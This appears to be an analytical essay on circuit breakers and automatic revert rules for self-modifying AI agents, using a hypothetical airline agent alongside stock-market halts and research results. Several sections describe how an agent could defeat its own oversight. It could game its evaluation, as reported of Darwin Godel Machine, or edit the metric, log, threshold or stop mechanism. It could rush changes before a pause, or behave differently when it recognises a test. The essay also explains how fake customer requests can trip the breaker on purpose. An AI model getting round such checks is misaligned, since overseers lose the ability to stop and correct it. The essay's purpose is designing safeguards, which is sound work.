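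Altman and Brockman therefore want to use other evaluations as well. They concede in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". The stop could be largely mechanical, but someone would have to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough for it to continue. At the first threshold, that decision would depend mainly on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The proposal doesn't say who would assess this.

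A developer that judged its own safeguards would have the same bias as in any voluntary pause. Anthropic has kept the power to make that judgment in its current delay in pretraining. It will extend the delay past January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. OpenAI already divides some of the authority internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. An advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording allows OpenAI to skip the second opinion, and neither body is independent of the company.

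Rivals would be poor judges too, since they gain whenever OpenAI has to wait. An outside evaluator with access to the model and no stake in its release would be less biased in either direction. If both the evaluator and the company had to agree to a restart, the company couldn't restart alone, though both could still be wrong if they relied on the same monitoring tools.

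## Breakers that trip too often

A breaker that keeps stopping the system for no reason makes things hard for whoever holds authority in an organisation. False trips have four main causes: noise in the score, too many metrics, people who behave differently because the breaker exists, and people who set it off on purpose. The trips look much the same in a log, but each cause needs a different remedy.

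### Noise and biased judges

With 100 tasks before and after each change, a revert rule with a 5-point threshold undoes about 19% of harmless changes. Larger samples reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Tayebati and colleagues had this problem while developing their system for overseeing self-written rules. The language models that judged the agent's work marked it down for using read-only tools that the system had given it. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% cited those tools as a reason for a lower score, and 31 scores were unjustified zeros. After the researchers told the judges to treat the tools neutrally, the share fell to 0.17% in a sample of 4,800 explanations, with one unjustified zero. The researchers found the fault by reading the explanations, which a breaker that receives only the scores can't do.

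### Twenty checks instead of one

Suppose the airline checks 20 metrics after each change, such as refund accuracy and politeness, and undoes the change if any of them falls too far. Each check has a 1% false-trip rate, and the checks are independent. The chance that a harmless change fails at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

That is nearly as high as the 19% from small samples, so the 4-of-20 rule would keep pausing a healthy agent. Yet an engineer who examined any one check would find it very reliable.

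The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-trip rate by the number of checks. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 20 checks may trip falsely only 0.05% of the time. The table shows what this costs if every metric normally stands at 80% and the threshold is 5 points:

| Checks | False trips per harmless change, uncorrected | Rate allowed for each check after correction | Tasks needed before and after |
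|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 690 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.2% | 1,060 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.05% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 1,770 |

Going from one check to 20 doubles the number of tasks the airline has to score. If it can't score more than 690, it has to raise the threshold from 5 points to about 7.1, which lowers the chance of catching a true 7-point loss in one metric from 82% to 48%.

Holm's method, a common refinement of the Bonferroni correction, doesn't help a breaker decide whether to trip. It applies the same strict limit to the largest fall and relaxes the limit only for the others, so it is mainly useful for finding out what else went wrong.

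The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more useful when a change slightly harms many metrics. For each metric, the operator calculates the probability that luck alone would produce a fall at least as large as the measured one. The breaker trips if the smallest of the 20 probabilities is at most 0.05%, if the two smallest are both at most 0.1%, if the three smallest are all at most 0.15%, and so on. When nothing is wrong and the metrics are independent, the false-trip rate is still 1%. However, when the breaker trips, some of the metrics it flags may be fine.

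Real metrics are usually correlated. If the share of solved cases falls, customers' ratings probably fall too, so the actual false-trip rate is below 18% and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. The airline can measure the rate by running all 20 checks on changes known to be harmless. It could also let only three metrics trigger a revert and record the other 17. The checks would then need about 940 tasks, but damage that showed up only in the other 17 metrics would last until somebody looked at them.

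### China's four-day breaker

After wild swings in share prices in 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5% below the previous day's close. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it reached the second limit in seven minutes. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that day, as Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) recount in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

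One likely fault was that the 5% limit was too tight for a volatile market. If an index follows a random path and typically moves 3% a day, it will be down 5% at some point on about one day in ten. If it typically moves 1% a day, a 7% fall by chance is almost impossible. Hui Chen, one of the paper's authors, argues that limits should depend on a market's normal volatility and therefore be wider in China than in the United States (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

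The two limits were also close together, as the American limits had been in 1997. On 27 October that year, the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and tripped the American breaker for the first time. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and within another 24 minutes the index had fallen 200 points further, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges and their industry regulator, says the consensus afterwards was that the limits had been too low, and that their closeness, together with the threat of closing for the day, may have added to the selling.

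The American limits had also tightened without anyone deciding that they should, because they were a fixed number of points and so shrank as a percentage whenever the index rose. The 350-point limit equaled about 5.4% of the index when the exchanges proposed it, several months before the breaker tripped. If an airline allowed its agent ten failed cases an hour, that limit would tighten in the same way as traffic grew.

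### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. If enough of them do, the price falls faster as it nears the limit, so the breaker helps cause the halt. This is called the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang show how it can arise even among investors who don't panic. Their model has two investors, an optimist who borrows money to buy extra shares and a pessimist who lends it. Without a breaker, the share price is an average of what the two think the shares are worth, weighted by their wealth:

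1/price = (optimist's share of wealth)/(optimist's valuation) + (pessimist's share of wealth)/(pessimist's valuation).

If the optimist holds 90% of the wealth and values a share at $100, and the pessimist values it at $98, the price is about $99.80. If the breaker trips and closes the market for the day, the optimist can't sell when bad news arrives, so holding shares bought with borrowed money becomes too risky. The optimist has to sell those shares before the closure to repay the loan, and the pessimist will pay only $98 for them. The price at the limit therefore depends entirely on the pessimist, even though the pessimist holds only 10% of the wealth.

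The optimist can foresee this and starts selling earlier, which pushes the price towards the limit. In the paper's main example, the breaker trips after a 5% fall. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the limit is about 6%, nearly twice what it would be without a breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, it is 4.5% instead of 3%, a smaller increase because there is less of the day left to be stuck in. The breaker makes days on which the price moves by more than 6.5% less common, but it makes days with a move of 4.5% to 6.5% more common.

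The model leaves out the main reason for having a breaker, which is to calm investors and give them time to find out what has happened. Its investors never panic or lack information, so a pause can't help them in either way. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that breakers look better in models where some traders know more than others.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) also tested the model's predictions. As Vereckey describes, it used S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest limit. As the market neared the limit, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster close to the limit. This fits the model, but falling markets tend to be more volatile anyway, so the pattern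 alone doesn't establish how much of it the breaker caused.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the 2016 halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility. The study covers only two days, and investors may have had other reasons to sell on those days.

The main evidence against a magnet effect comes from the four American halts of March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to sell. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On the other three days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed, which suggests that the 7% threshold was not drawing the index towards it.

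These arguments have limits too. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so traders had little time to react to the approaching limit. WFE and most of the working group's members also represent the exchanges that run the breakers. The Golub Center thought prices did seem to fall faster as they neared the limit.

Studies of price limits on single shares are inconclusive. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues for the opposite effect, in which trading calms near the limit.

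Differences in design may partly explain the conflict. The Chinese and 1997 American breakers could close the market for the day after a modest fall, while the halts of 2020 lasted 15 minutes. Traders have much less reason to hurry before a short halt. The working group drew no conclusion about the present 20% limit, which would close the American market for the day, because the index has never come near enough to test it.

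### Could a self-modifying system rush towards a pause?

The following argument about AI systems is an inference from markets. A magnet effect requires someone who can see that the limit is near, would lose something in a pause, and can act before the pause starts. The airline's developers could meet all three conditions.

Suppose the agent has had three reverts in its last 20 changes, and the oldest will stay in the window for ten more changes. At the normal 5% revert rate, the chance of a fourth revert in that time, which would trip the breaker, is 40%. Knowing that a pause would hold up their work, the developers tell the agent to put its waiting changes live with less testing. If this doubles the revert rate to 10%, the chance of a trip rises to 65%. The prospect of a pause has then made a pause more likely, by leading to real failures that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

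An agent could do the same if it could see its revert count and its training rewarded it for getting changes adopted. It could also become more cautious near the limit, like the traders in the WFE study. An agent has no reason to do either if it can't see the count and its training gives it no incentive to avoid pauses.

The airline can weaken the incentive by letting the agent keep drafting and testing changes during a pause, so that it loses less work. The airline should also be careful about choosing a limit from old logs. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that data from before a breaker existed can severely understate how often it will trip. An operator who relies on such data may set the limit too tight.

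### Tripping a breaker on purpose

A website that locks an account after five wrong passwords also lets anyone who knows the username lock out the account's owner. Any automatic stop has this weakness if outsiders can influence what it measures.

The airline's revert rule is exposed in this way because its score comes from conversations with customers. Someone posing as a customer can cause a failure by requesting something the agent can't do. An 80% success rate drops by 5 points if about 6% of the conversations scored after a change are fake, which is six or seven in a sample of 100, or 43 in a sample of 690. A steady stream of fake requests would soon lower the baseline too, so the attacker has to start and stop. Sending them after four changes in 20 would pause the agent.

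A fraudster could profit from frequent pauses and reverts. If a mistaken instruction makes the agent pay undeserved refunds, a pause stops the agent from correcting the instruction, and the refunds continue until staff notice. Repeated reverts could also bring back an old version with a known weakness.

One defence is to score an unmodified copy of the agent on the same requests, since a fake request should lower both scores. This takes more computing, and a real customer can talk to only one of the two agents, so the copy has to work from a recording, in which the customer can't respond to what it says. Another defence is to count only conversations with people who have a booking. That makes an attack more expensive but leaves out everyone who contacts the airline before buying a ticket.

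### The shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues built a safety shield that checked every movement command for their simulated robots and changed or discarded unsafe ones. They tested it on six tasks, running each one 50 times with the shield on and 50 times with it off. During the runs, they inserted unsafe commands, such as moves towards the edge of the workspace.

On the five one-arm tasks, the shield removed 98.2% to 100% of safety violations. It did this by discarding 97.9% to 100% of all commands, so the robot barely moved. With the shield on, the robots completed none of the six tasks.

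The cause was a badly placed limit. The researchers had marked out a forbidden zone 10 centimetres across, and the shield added a margin of 8 centimetres on each side. This made a zone 26 centimetres across in the middle of the space that the arm had to move through. When the arm was inside it, the shield replaced every command with no movement. The original test counted violations, blocked commands and computing time but not completed tasks, so the shield looked nearly perfect.

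The lack of completed tasks with the shield on is weak evidence that the shield hindered the robots. With it off, they completed only the sixth task, which used two arms, and only in 2% of attempts. Four of the other tasks used untrained controllers, which were unlikely to succeed even without the shield. The share of discarded commands is better evidence of how much the shield hindered them.

Tests of a breaker should therefore measure how much work it lets continue as well as how much harm it prevents. The airline could replay a set of changes known to be good, mixed with some deliberately bad ones, and report how many of each went live. A breaker that blocked every change would stop all the bad ones, but also all the good ones. The gate in the same study rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions, so it did far better by this measure than the shield. Qin and colleagues suggest a similar check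 for robots, confirming that the limits allow a movement already known to be safe.

### What false trips do to people

People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The airline's engineers would have some reason to stop paying attention under the 4-of-20 rule, because only about one trip in six comes from a real fault. An engineer who lifts every pause without investigating would be right about five times out of six. Under the 8-of-40 rule, about 82% of trips would come from a real fault. That rule takes 28 hours to detect the fault instead of 14, but engineers would make up some of the extra 14 hours if they took its trips more seriously.

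False trips also create pressure to loosen the rule. After the halts of 1997, the American exchanges raised their limits to 10%, 20% and 30%. After the Flash Crash of 2010, which didn't trip the breaker, they lowered the limits to the present 7%, 13% and 20%. In 2016, an advisory subcommittee pointed to China's experience and proposed returning the first limit to 10%. The MWCB Working Group later rejected this and compared the repeated changes to a swinging pendulum.

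Each of these proposals followed one or two dramatic events, which are weak evidence of how often a rule trips falsely. If the airline has chosen a rule that is expected to trip falsely 2.5 times a month, two false trips in the first month are no reason to loosen it, but ten would be. Writing down the expected number beforehand makes it easier to resist a manager who wants the breaker switched off after the first bad week.

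A breaker may trip unnecessarily even during a real and serious event. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunction as it neared the limit in March 2020, and would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as a fall in price.

### A second signal and two-out-of-three voting

Tayebati and colleagues require a second sign of trouble after an alarm for a similar purpose. This requirement filters out some noise, but it also discards real problems that show up in only one signal.

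Nuclear plants use voting to limit that loss. A reactor's protection system commonly has three or four separate sensors for the same quantity, and shuts the reactor down when two of them cross the limit. Suppose each sensor trips falsely 1% of the time and misses 10% of real faults, independently of the others:

| Rule | False-trip rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 10% |
| Either of two | 2% | 1% |
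| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

If *p* is the error rate of one sensor, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, whereas a rule with two sensors reduces one and increases the other. However, voting requires three sensors, and it may be slower than a single sensor because it has to wait for a second one to cross the limit.

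The improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. If a tenth of each sensor's false trips come from a cause that affects all three, the false-trip rate is about 0.12%, four times the figure in the table. If half come from a shared cause, the rate is 0.5%, and voting removes only half the false trips. If half the misses also have a shared cause, the miss rate is 5.8% instead of 2.8%.

Three language models scoring the airline's agent could easily share causes of error. If all three received the same instructions as the judges that Tayebati and colleagues first used, they might all mark the agent down for using the same harmless tools. They would also score the same conversations. If the 100 conversations after a change happen to be unusually hard, even accurate judges will all report a real fall in the score and vote to undo a harmless change. The airline would do better to combine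 a language model's score, a program that checks the bookings database, and a count of customer complaints, each based on different conversations. Complaints can take days to arrive, though, so the vote based on them would often come too late to stop the next change.

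## Breakers that trip too late or not at all

Unlike a false trip, a missed trip leaves no record for engineers to investigate, so an operator can run a useless breaker for months and assume that nothing is wrong. In some of the misses described earlier, the limit was on the wrong quantity or too far out. Failing banks' capital fell too late for a capital limit to save them, the Dow didn't fall far enough to reach its limit in the Flash Crash, and one group of damaged robots lost too little reward to trip the revert rule. A better limit would have helped in those cases, but it helps much less when harm appears after the window has passed, when small losses add up, when the verifier can no longer distinguish good work from bad or favours the changed version, or when the system can alter what the breaker measures.

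### Harm that appears weeks later

Suppose one of the airline agent's edits drops the payment reference from refund confirmations. Customers still leave the conversation satisfied, so the score doesn't move. Three weeks later, people whose refunds never arrived start to complain, and nobody can trace their payments. The agent has made 840 changes since that edit, and the breaker's window covers only the last 20.

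Harm can also arrive late because a later change causes it. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents often lose abilities they had mastered as they acquire new ones, whether they adapt their workflows, skills, memory or model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured such losses on trading tasks built from real and simulated market data. Each agent practised one kind of task twice and then three unrelated kinds. The researchers tested it on the original kind before and after the unrelated practice. The table compares an agent that never updates with one that revises its stored skills by a method called SkillOpt:

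| | Agent that never updates | Agent using SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Retests with a lower score | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Average fall, when there was one | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Average fall in the worst tenth of retests | 7.5 | 12.7 |

The falls are measured in the benchmark's own units. The agent that never updates has nothing to forget, so its falls are chance variation. An operator who only counted falls would think SkillOpt slightly safer than no updates, although its average loss was more than 50% larger. The other eight methods in the comparison had smaller average losses than the agent that never updated.

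The remedy is to recheck old changes after a delay. Lin and colleagues ran the same tasks with the agent's stored skills switched on and then off, which shows what the skills still contribute. The airline could do the same for each change after a week and again after a month. Running 100 stored conversations with the change on and 100 with it off for each recheck would add up to 16,000 conversations a day, so the airline would probably have to limit rechecks to changes that affect money or bookings. A recheck also needs information that wasn't available at the start, such as complaints or payment records, because otherwise it would repeat the test that missed the lost payment references.

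Approval at the start is weak evidence that an update will help on new tasks. In the trading study, updates were checked when an agent saved them, and the verdict agreed with the results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5%. Both changes came mainly from accepting fewer updates, since the stricter rules agreed with the results on unseen tasks no more often.

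### Seventy rules that each passed the test

Tayebati and colleagues found that their agent declined gradually as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Its lead over the unmodified copy was 0.017 in the first quarter of the run, then 0.009, 0.006 and −0.016 in the next three, while the text it processed per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the copy's. The agent still averaged slightly higher over the whole run, 0.662 to 0.658, so the decline doesn't show in the overall average.

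The researchers suggest two explanations, which their data can't separate. The growing collection may have divided the agent's attention, or rules that were sound individually may have conflicted. The decline may also be partly luck. A trend this strong would appear by chance in about 2% of runs, so the chance of seeing at least one in the five runs with quarterly figures is about 10%. On the same benchmark, an agent using another model went from 10 rules to 47 with no clear decline.

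Their system did include a check for this problem. It replays every stored case with all the current rules in force, and fails the whole collection if any case loses 0.05 or more on any metric. It could not have registered this decline, for three reasons:

- It replays only sessions in which the system had confirmed a failure, while the decline was spread over all tasks.
- It looks for a drop of 0.05 in a single case, while the final deficit was an average of 0.016.
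- A replay may not reproduce how the agent searches a large collection of rules during live work, which may be where the trouble lies.

Comparing the agent with its unmodified copy did reveal the decline, but detecting such small losses takes a lot of data. By the formula used earlier for revert thresholds, the airline would need about 6,800 conversations on each side for a 1.6-point threshold with a 1% false alarm rate. A nightly comparison on 1,000 conversations provides that many in a week. The airline could also limit the number of active rules, which the experiment didn't do, and make the agent merge or retire old rules before adding more.

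*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets out conditions under which accepted changes do add up to a guaranteed gain. Each change must improve on the previous version by a known minimum, the mix of users' tasks must stay the same, and the tests' chances of error must add up to no more than a fixed limit. If the airline accepted a 5% chance of any error in a month of 1,200 changes, each test could be wrong only about 0.004% of the time.

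Losses can also build up in something the task score doesn't cover. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed a web-browsing agent through more than 800 updates based on harmless tasks, and tested it periodically on a safety benchmark. The share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from about 52% to over 55%. That averages less than 0.004 points per update, so no test of a single change could detect it. (The starting rate of 52% was arguably a bigger problem than the rise.)

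Permissions can grow in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a policy, and finally authority to use a tool. At the airline, a customer's remark that "gold members get instant refunds" might enter the agent's notes, then its refund procedure, and then the rule for when it may pay without checking. Each edit looks minor, so the survey recommends recording every step and reviewing the sequence as a whole.

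### A judge that gives every version the same score

A revert rule subtracts one score from another. If the judge gives every version the same score, the difference is always zero, and the rule never undoes anything.

The judge that Wang and Qi found stuck on their platform scored sets of training examples from 0 to 1 and was supposed to give unbalanced sets lower scores. In the configuration then in use, which drew examples from three tasks, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied 33% or 83% of the examples. With six tasks, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew, so a test on six tasks would not have revealed the fault.

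The judge silently ignored imbalance in 9 of the 37 configurations, all of which used the deployed model, the smallest of the three tested. Both larger models responded to the imbalance when given the same inputs. Stating the rule as a number in the prompt also fixed the problem. When told to score a set at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of it, the judge complied in all 16 settings where the limit applied.

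Wang and Qi propose two cheap tests for such failures:

- **Delete the signal.** Remove all trace of the property that the judge is meant to assess, and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the judge is ignoring the property. Their version took 40 calls to the model.
- **Check the guarantees.** List the technical settings that the judge relies on, such as a fixed output format, and send inputs that would produce a different answer if the setting had no effect. Three of the platform's settings failed. In one case, the company's own gateway dropped the format instruction without reporting it.

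The operator has to repeat the tests whenever the judge's model, prompt or request format changes. They reveal a judge that has stopped working, but not how good a working one is. For that, Wang and Qi measure verifier strength, the correlation between a verifier's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference:

strength = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

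Here *TP* counts the good conversations that the verifier passes, *TN* the bad ones it fails, *FP* the bad ones it passes, and *FN* the good ones it fails. On 80 airline conversations, their language-model judge had *TP* = 30, *TN* = 38, *FP* = 4 and *FN* = 8, which gives the 0.70 reported earlier. A judge that passes everything has a strength of 0, but its accuracy would still be 80% at an airline whose agent solves 80% of its cases.

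A weak judge also shrinks the losses that a breaker sees. If it passes a share α of failed conversations and fails a share φ of successful ones, then

measured loss = true loss × (1 − α − φ).

For the judge above, α is 4/42 and φ is 8/38, so the multiplier is 0.69. A 5-point threshold trips only when the true loss reaches about 7.2 points. For a judge that passes everything, the multiplier is zero.

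The airline can watch for a stuck judge by setting an alarm for too few reverts as well as too many. At the normal rate of 5%, the agent would go 90 changes without a revert only about once in 50 days. A longer run without a revert is a reason to check the judge, though the agent may simply have improved.

A breaker should also trip when a score is missing. In the system that Tayebati and colleagues built, the agent carries on if its scores arrive late or the program that checks outcomes crashes. That makes sense for serving customers, but not for letting edits accumulate. If the scoring service fails for an hour each month, the airline has only one short pause a month. Similarly, Wang and Qi's platform doesn't release a new change automatically if a check can't run.

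### A judge that prefers the new version

A revert rule can fail to trip if the judge overrates the new version more than the old one. For example, the airline's agent might start ending every conversation with "I'm glad we could resolve this for you." If the judge takes such sentences as evidence of success, the score will rise even if the agent solves fewer cases. A judge that overrates every version equally does little harm, because the error cancels out when the rule subtracts one score from the other.

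Lonkar simulated this kind of bias. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten proposed changes, and each change was equally likely to raise performance by 25 points or lower it by 10. The acceptance rule required convincing evidence of a gain of at least 5 points. The table gives the number of campaigns in which the rule accepted at least one harmful change:

| Points the judge adds to a new version | How a harmful change appears | Judge's scores taken at face value | Scores corrected for bias |
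|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 25 | +15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The three exceptions in the last row are probably campaigns that contained no harmful changes. If each of ten changes is equally likely to be good or harmful, all ten will be good in about one campaign in 1,024. Increasing the sample from 5,000 observations to 20,000 or 80,000 didn't change the result, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the inflated score.

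The correction requires a separate sample scored by both the everyday judge and a trusted procedure. The rule estimates how much the judge overrates the change and subtracts the highest plausible amount. With 5,000 observations and a 25-point bias, the corrected rule accepted only about 66% of the good changes, while the uncorrected rule accepted all of them. The corrected rule also accepted all of them at the two larger sample sizes.

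The correction also fails if the separate calibration sample isn't representative. When Lonkar set the bias to 25 points but gave that sample a bias of only 5, the corrected rule accepted a harmful change in every campaign. The airline could make this mistake by calibrating on conversations from before the agent adopted its cheerful endings. These results all come from a simulation with invented effects, so they don't show how often real judges are this biased.

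The bias can also grow if the judge changes along with the agent. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) warns that in content-generation tasks, gaming of the score can compound unless the judge is frozen. Freezing stops the judge from drifting but preserves its existing preferences. An agent that keeps whatever scores well will still move towards them, so the airline would also need to check a sample of conversations against its booking records.

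### A breaker that the agent can edit

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes coding agents that rewrite their own code, reports a case in which an agent gamed its own evaluation. A breaker has the same weakness if the system can reach any of its parts. The system doesn't need to intend this, as some ordinary-looking edits at the airline show:

| Part within the agent's reach | Edit | Effect on the breaker |
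|---|---|---|
| Metric | Simplify the scoring script so that unfinished conversations no longer count | Cases that the agent abandons disappear from the score |
| Log | Delete entries more than an hour old to save space | Fewer than two changes usually remain, so four reverts never accumulate |
| Threshold | Raise a limit in a shared settings file to reduce interruptions | Larger losses stay in force |
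| Stop mechanism | Rewrite the code that installs updates | The breaker trips, but edits still take effect |

Any one of these edits disables the breaker, even if the other three parts are sound. The system must therefore not be allowed to change the metric, the log, the threshold or the stop mechanism. This restriction must also cover the stored earlier versions and the permissions that enforce it.

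The agents that Tayebati and colleagues tested could propose rules but had no tools for editing the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of approvals. The researchers assumed that the agents would not try to get around these limits, for example by storing instructions elsewhere. Lonkar requires a controller independent of the new version to monitor and stop its trial, and forbids the version from changing itself during the trial. *Darwin Godel Machine* suggests exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

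Separating the scoring program from the agent can protect the program but not all the data it scores, because the agent writes its side of every conversation. The bookings database isn't fully independent either, because the agent makes and cancels bookings. The airline would do better to base at least one measure on a record the agent can't write to, such as the bank's record of refunds paid.

### Planting faults to count the misses

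An operator can't use the log to count the faults a breaker missed, but can plant known faults and count how many the breaker catches. Qin and colleagues did this by deliberately damaging their robots' controllers. The airline could delete the instruction "confirm before any cancellation" from a copy of the agent, run the copy on stored conversations, and see whether the revert rule restores the instruction.

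If the breaker catches all of 59 planted faults, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar faults, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At one fault a day, the test takes about two months. Wang and Qi give the same figure of 59 for showing that a judge passes no more than 5% of failed tasks. The faults have to be different from each other. The four wrong approvals by Wang and Qi's judge all came from one task that it was given four times, so counting them separately would have made its error rate look much more certain than it was.

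The engineers also need to know the size of each fault, because the catch rate depends on it, as it did in the robot tests. They should include a series of small losses, a judge that always returns the same value and a log that stops recording, because a test with only large, sudden faults would miss most of the problems described here.

Testing on a copy protects customers but doesn't show that the live pause works. To test the live pause, engineers can add four false reverts to the count at a quiet time and check that the agent's next edit doesn't take effect. The agent shouldn't be able to recognise either kind of test, or it could learn to behave differently during one.

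### A cap on changes per day

The remedies so far make detection more likely. A cap on the number of changes limits the damage when detection is late, even if nobody knows what kind of fault to expect.

Take the earlier worst case, in which every change lowers performance by the full 2% that the revert rule allows, and suppose that only the nightly comparison with a fixed version can catch the accumulated loss. An agent that starts the day at 80% is at 80% × 0.98*ᴺ* after *N* changes. With 12,000 conversations a day and evenly spaced changes, the damage before the nightly check is:

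| Cap on changes per day | Success rate by the nightly check | Extra failed conversations that day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the present rate) | 36% | 3,100 |
| 20 | 53% | 1,800 |
| 10 | 65% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 380 |

The airline would have to limit itself to three changes a day to keep the worst day's loss within 5 points. That is very strict for a case in which every change does harm. A limit of ten a day might be a reasonable compromise, since it removes about two-thirds of the extra failures.

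A cap also lets each change be tested on more conversations. At 40 changes a day, each gets only 300 conversations, and a 5-point threshold undoes about 6% of harmless changes. At 17 changes a day, each gets about 700, which reduces that to 1%.

The cap is most useful when detection takes a fixed amount of time. In the three weeks before customers complain about missing payment references, the agent makes 840 changes at its present rate but only 210 with a cap of ten a day, so engineers have far fewer to search and repair. The cap does little for the 4-of-20 rule, which depends on the number of changes, not on elapsed time. That rule still takes about 23 changes to detect a 20% revert rate, so the agent makes the same number of bad changes before the pause. Those changes also stay in force longer, because the agent takes more than two days to make 23 changes instead of 14 hours. An airline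 that adopts a cap should therefore keep a check that runs on a fixed schedule.

This slows improvement, though perhaps by less than it seems. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) reports early evidence that the quality of an agent's updates matters more than their frequency, though its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual updates. The airline's agent could draft 40 changes and release the ten that do best in testing. But Lin and colleagues found that when an agent drafted four candidates instead of one, the best candidate was better, but the agent's choice fell further short of it. The airline would therefore discard some good changes because it couldn't identify them.

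An agent could also get around the cap by bundling several edits into one. The cap should therefore limit the size of each edit as well as the number, for example by allowing each edit to change only one tool or one section of the prompt. Even then, one bad edit to the refund instructions could cost more than a hundred badly worded greetings. A daily limit on the agent's total refunds, enforced by the payment system, would limit that loss directly.
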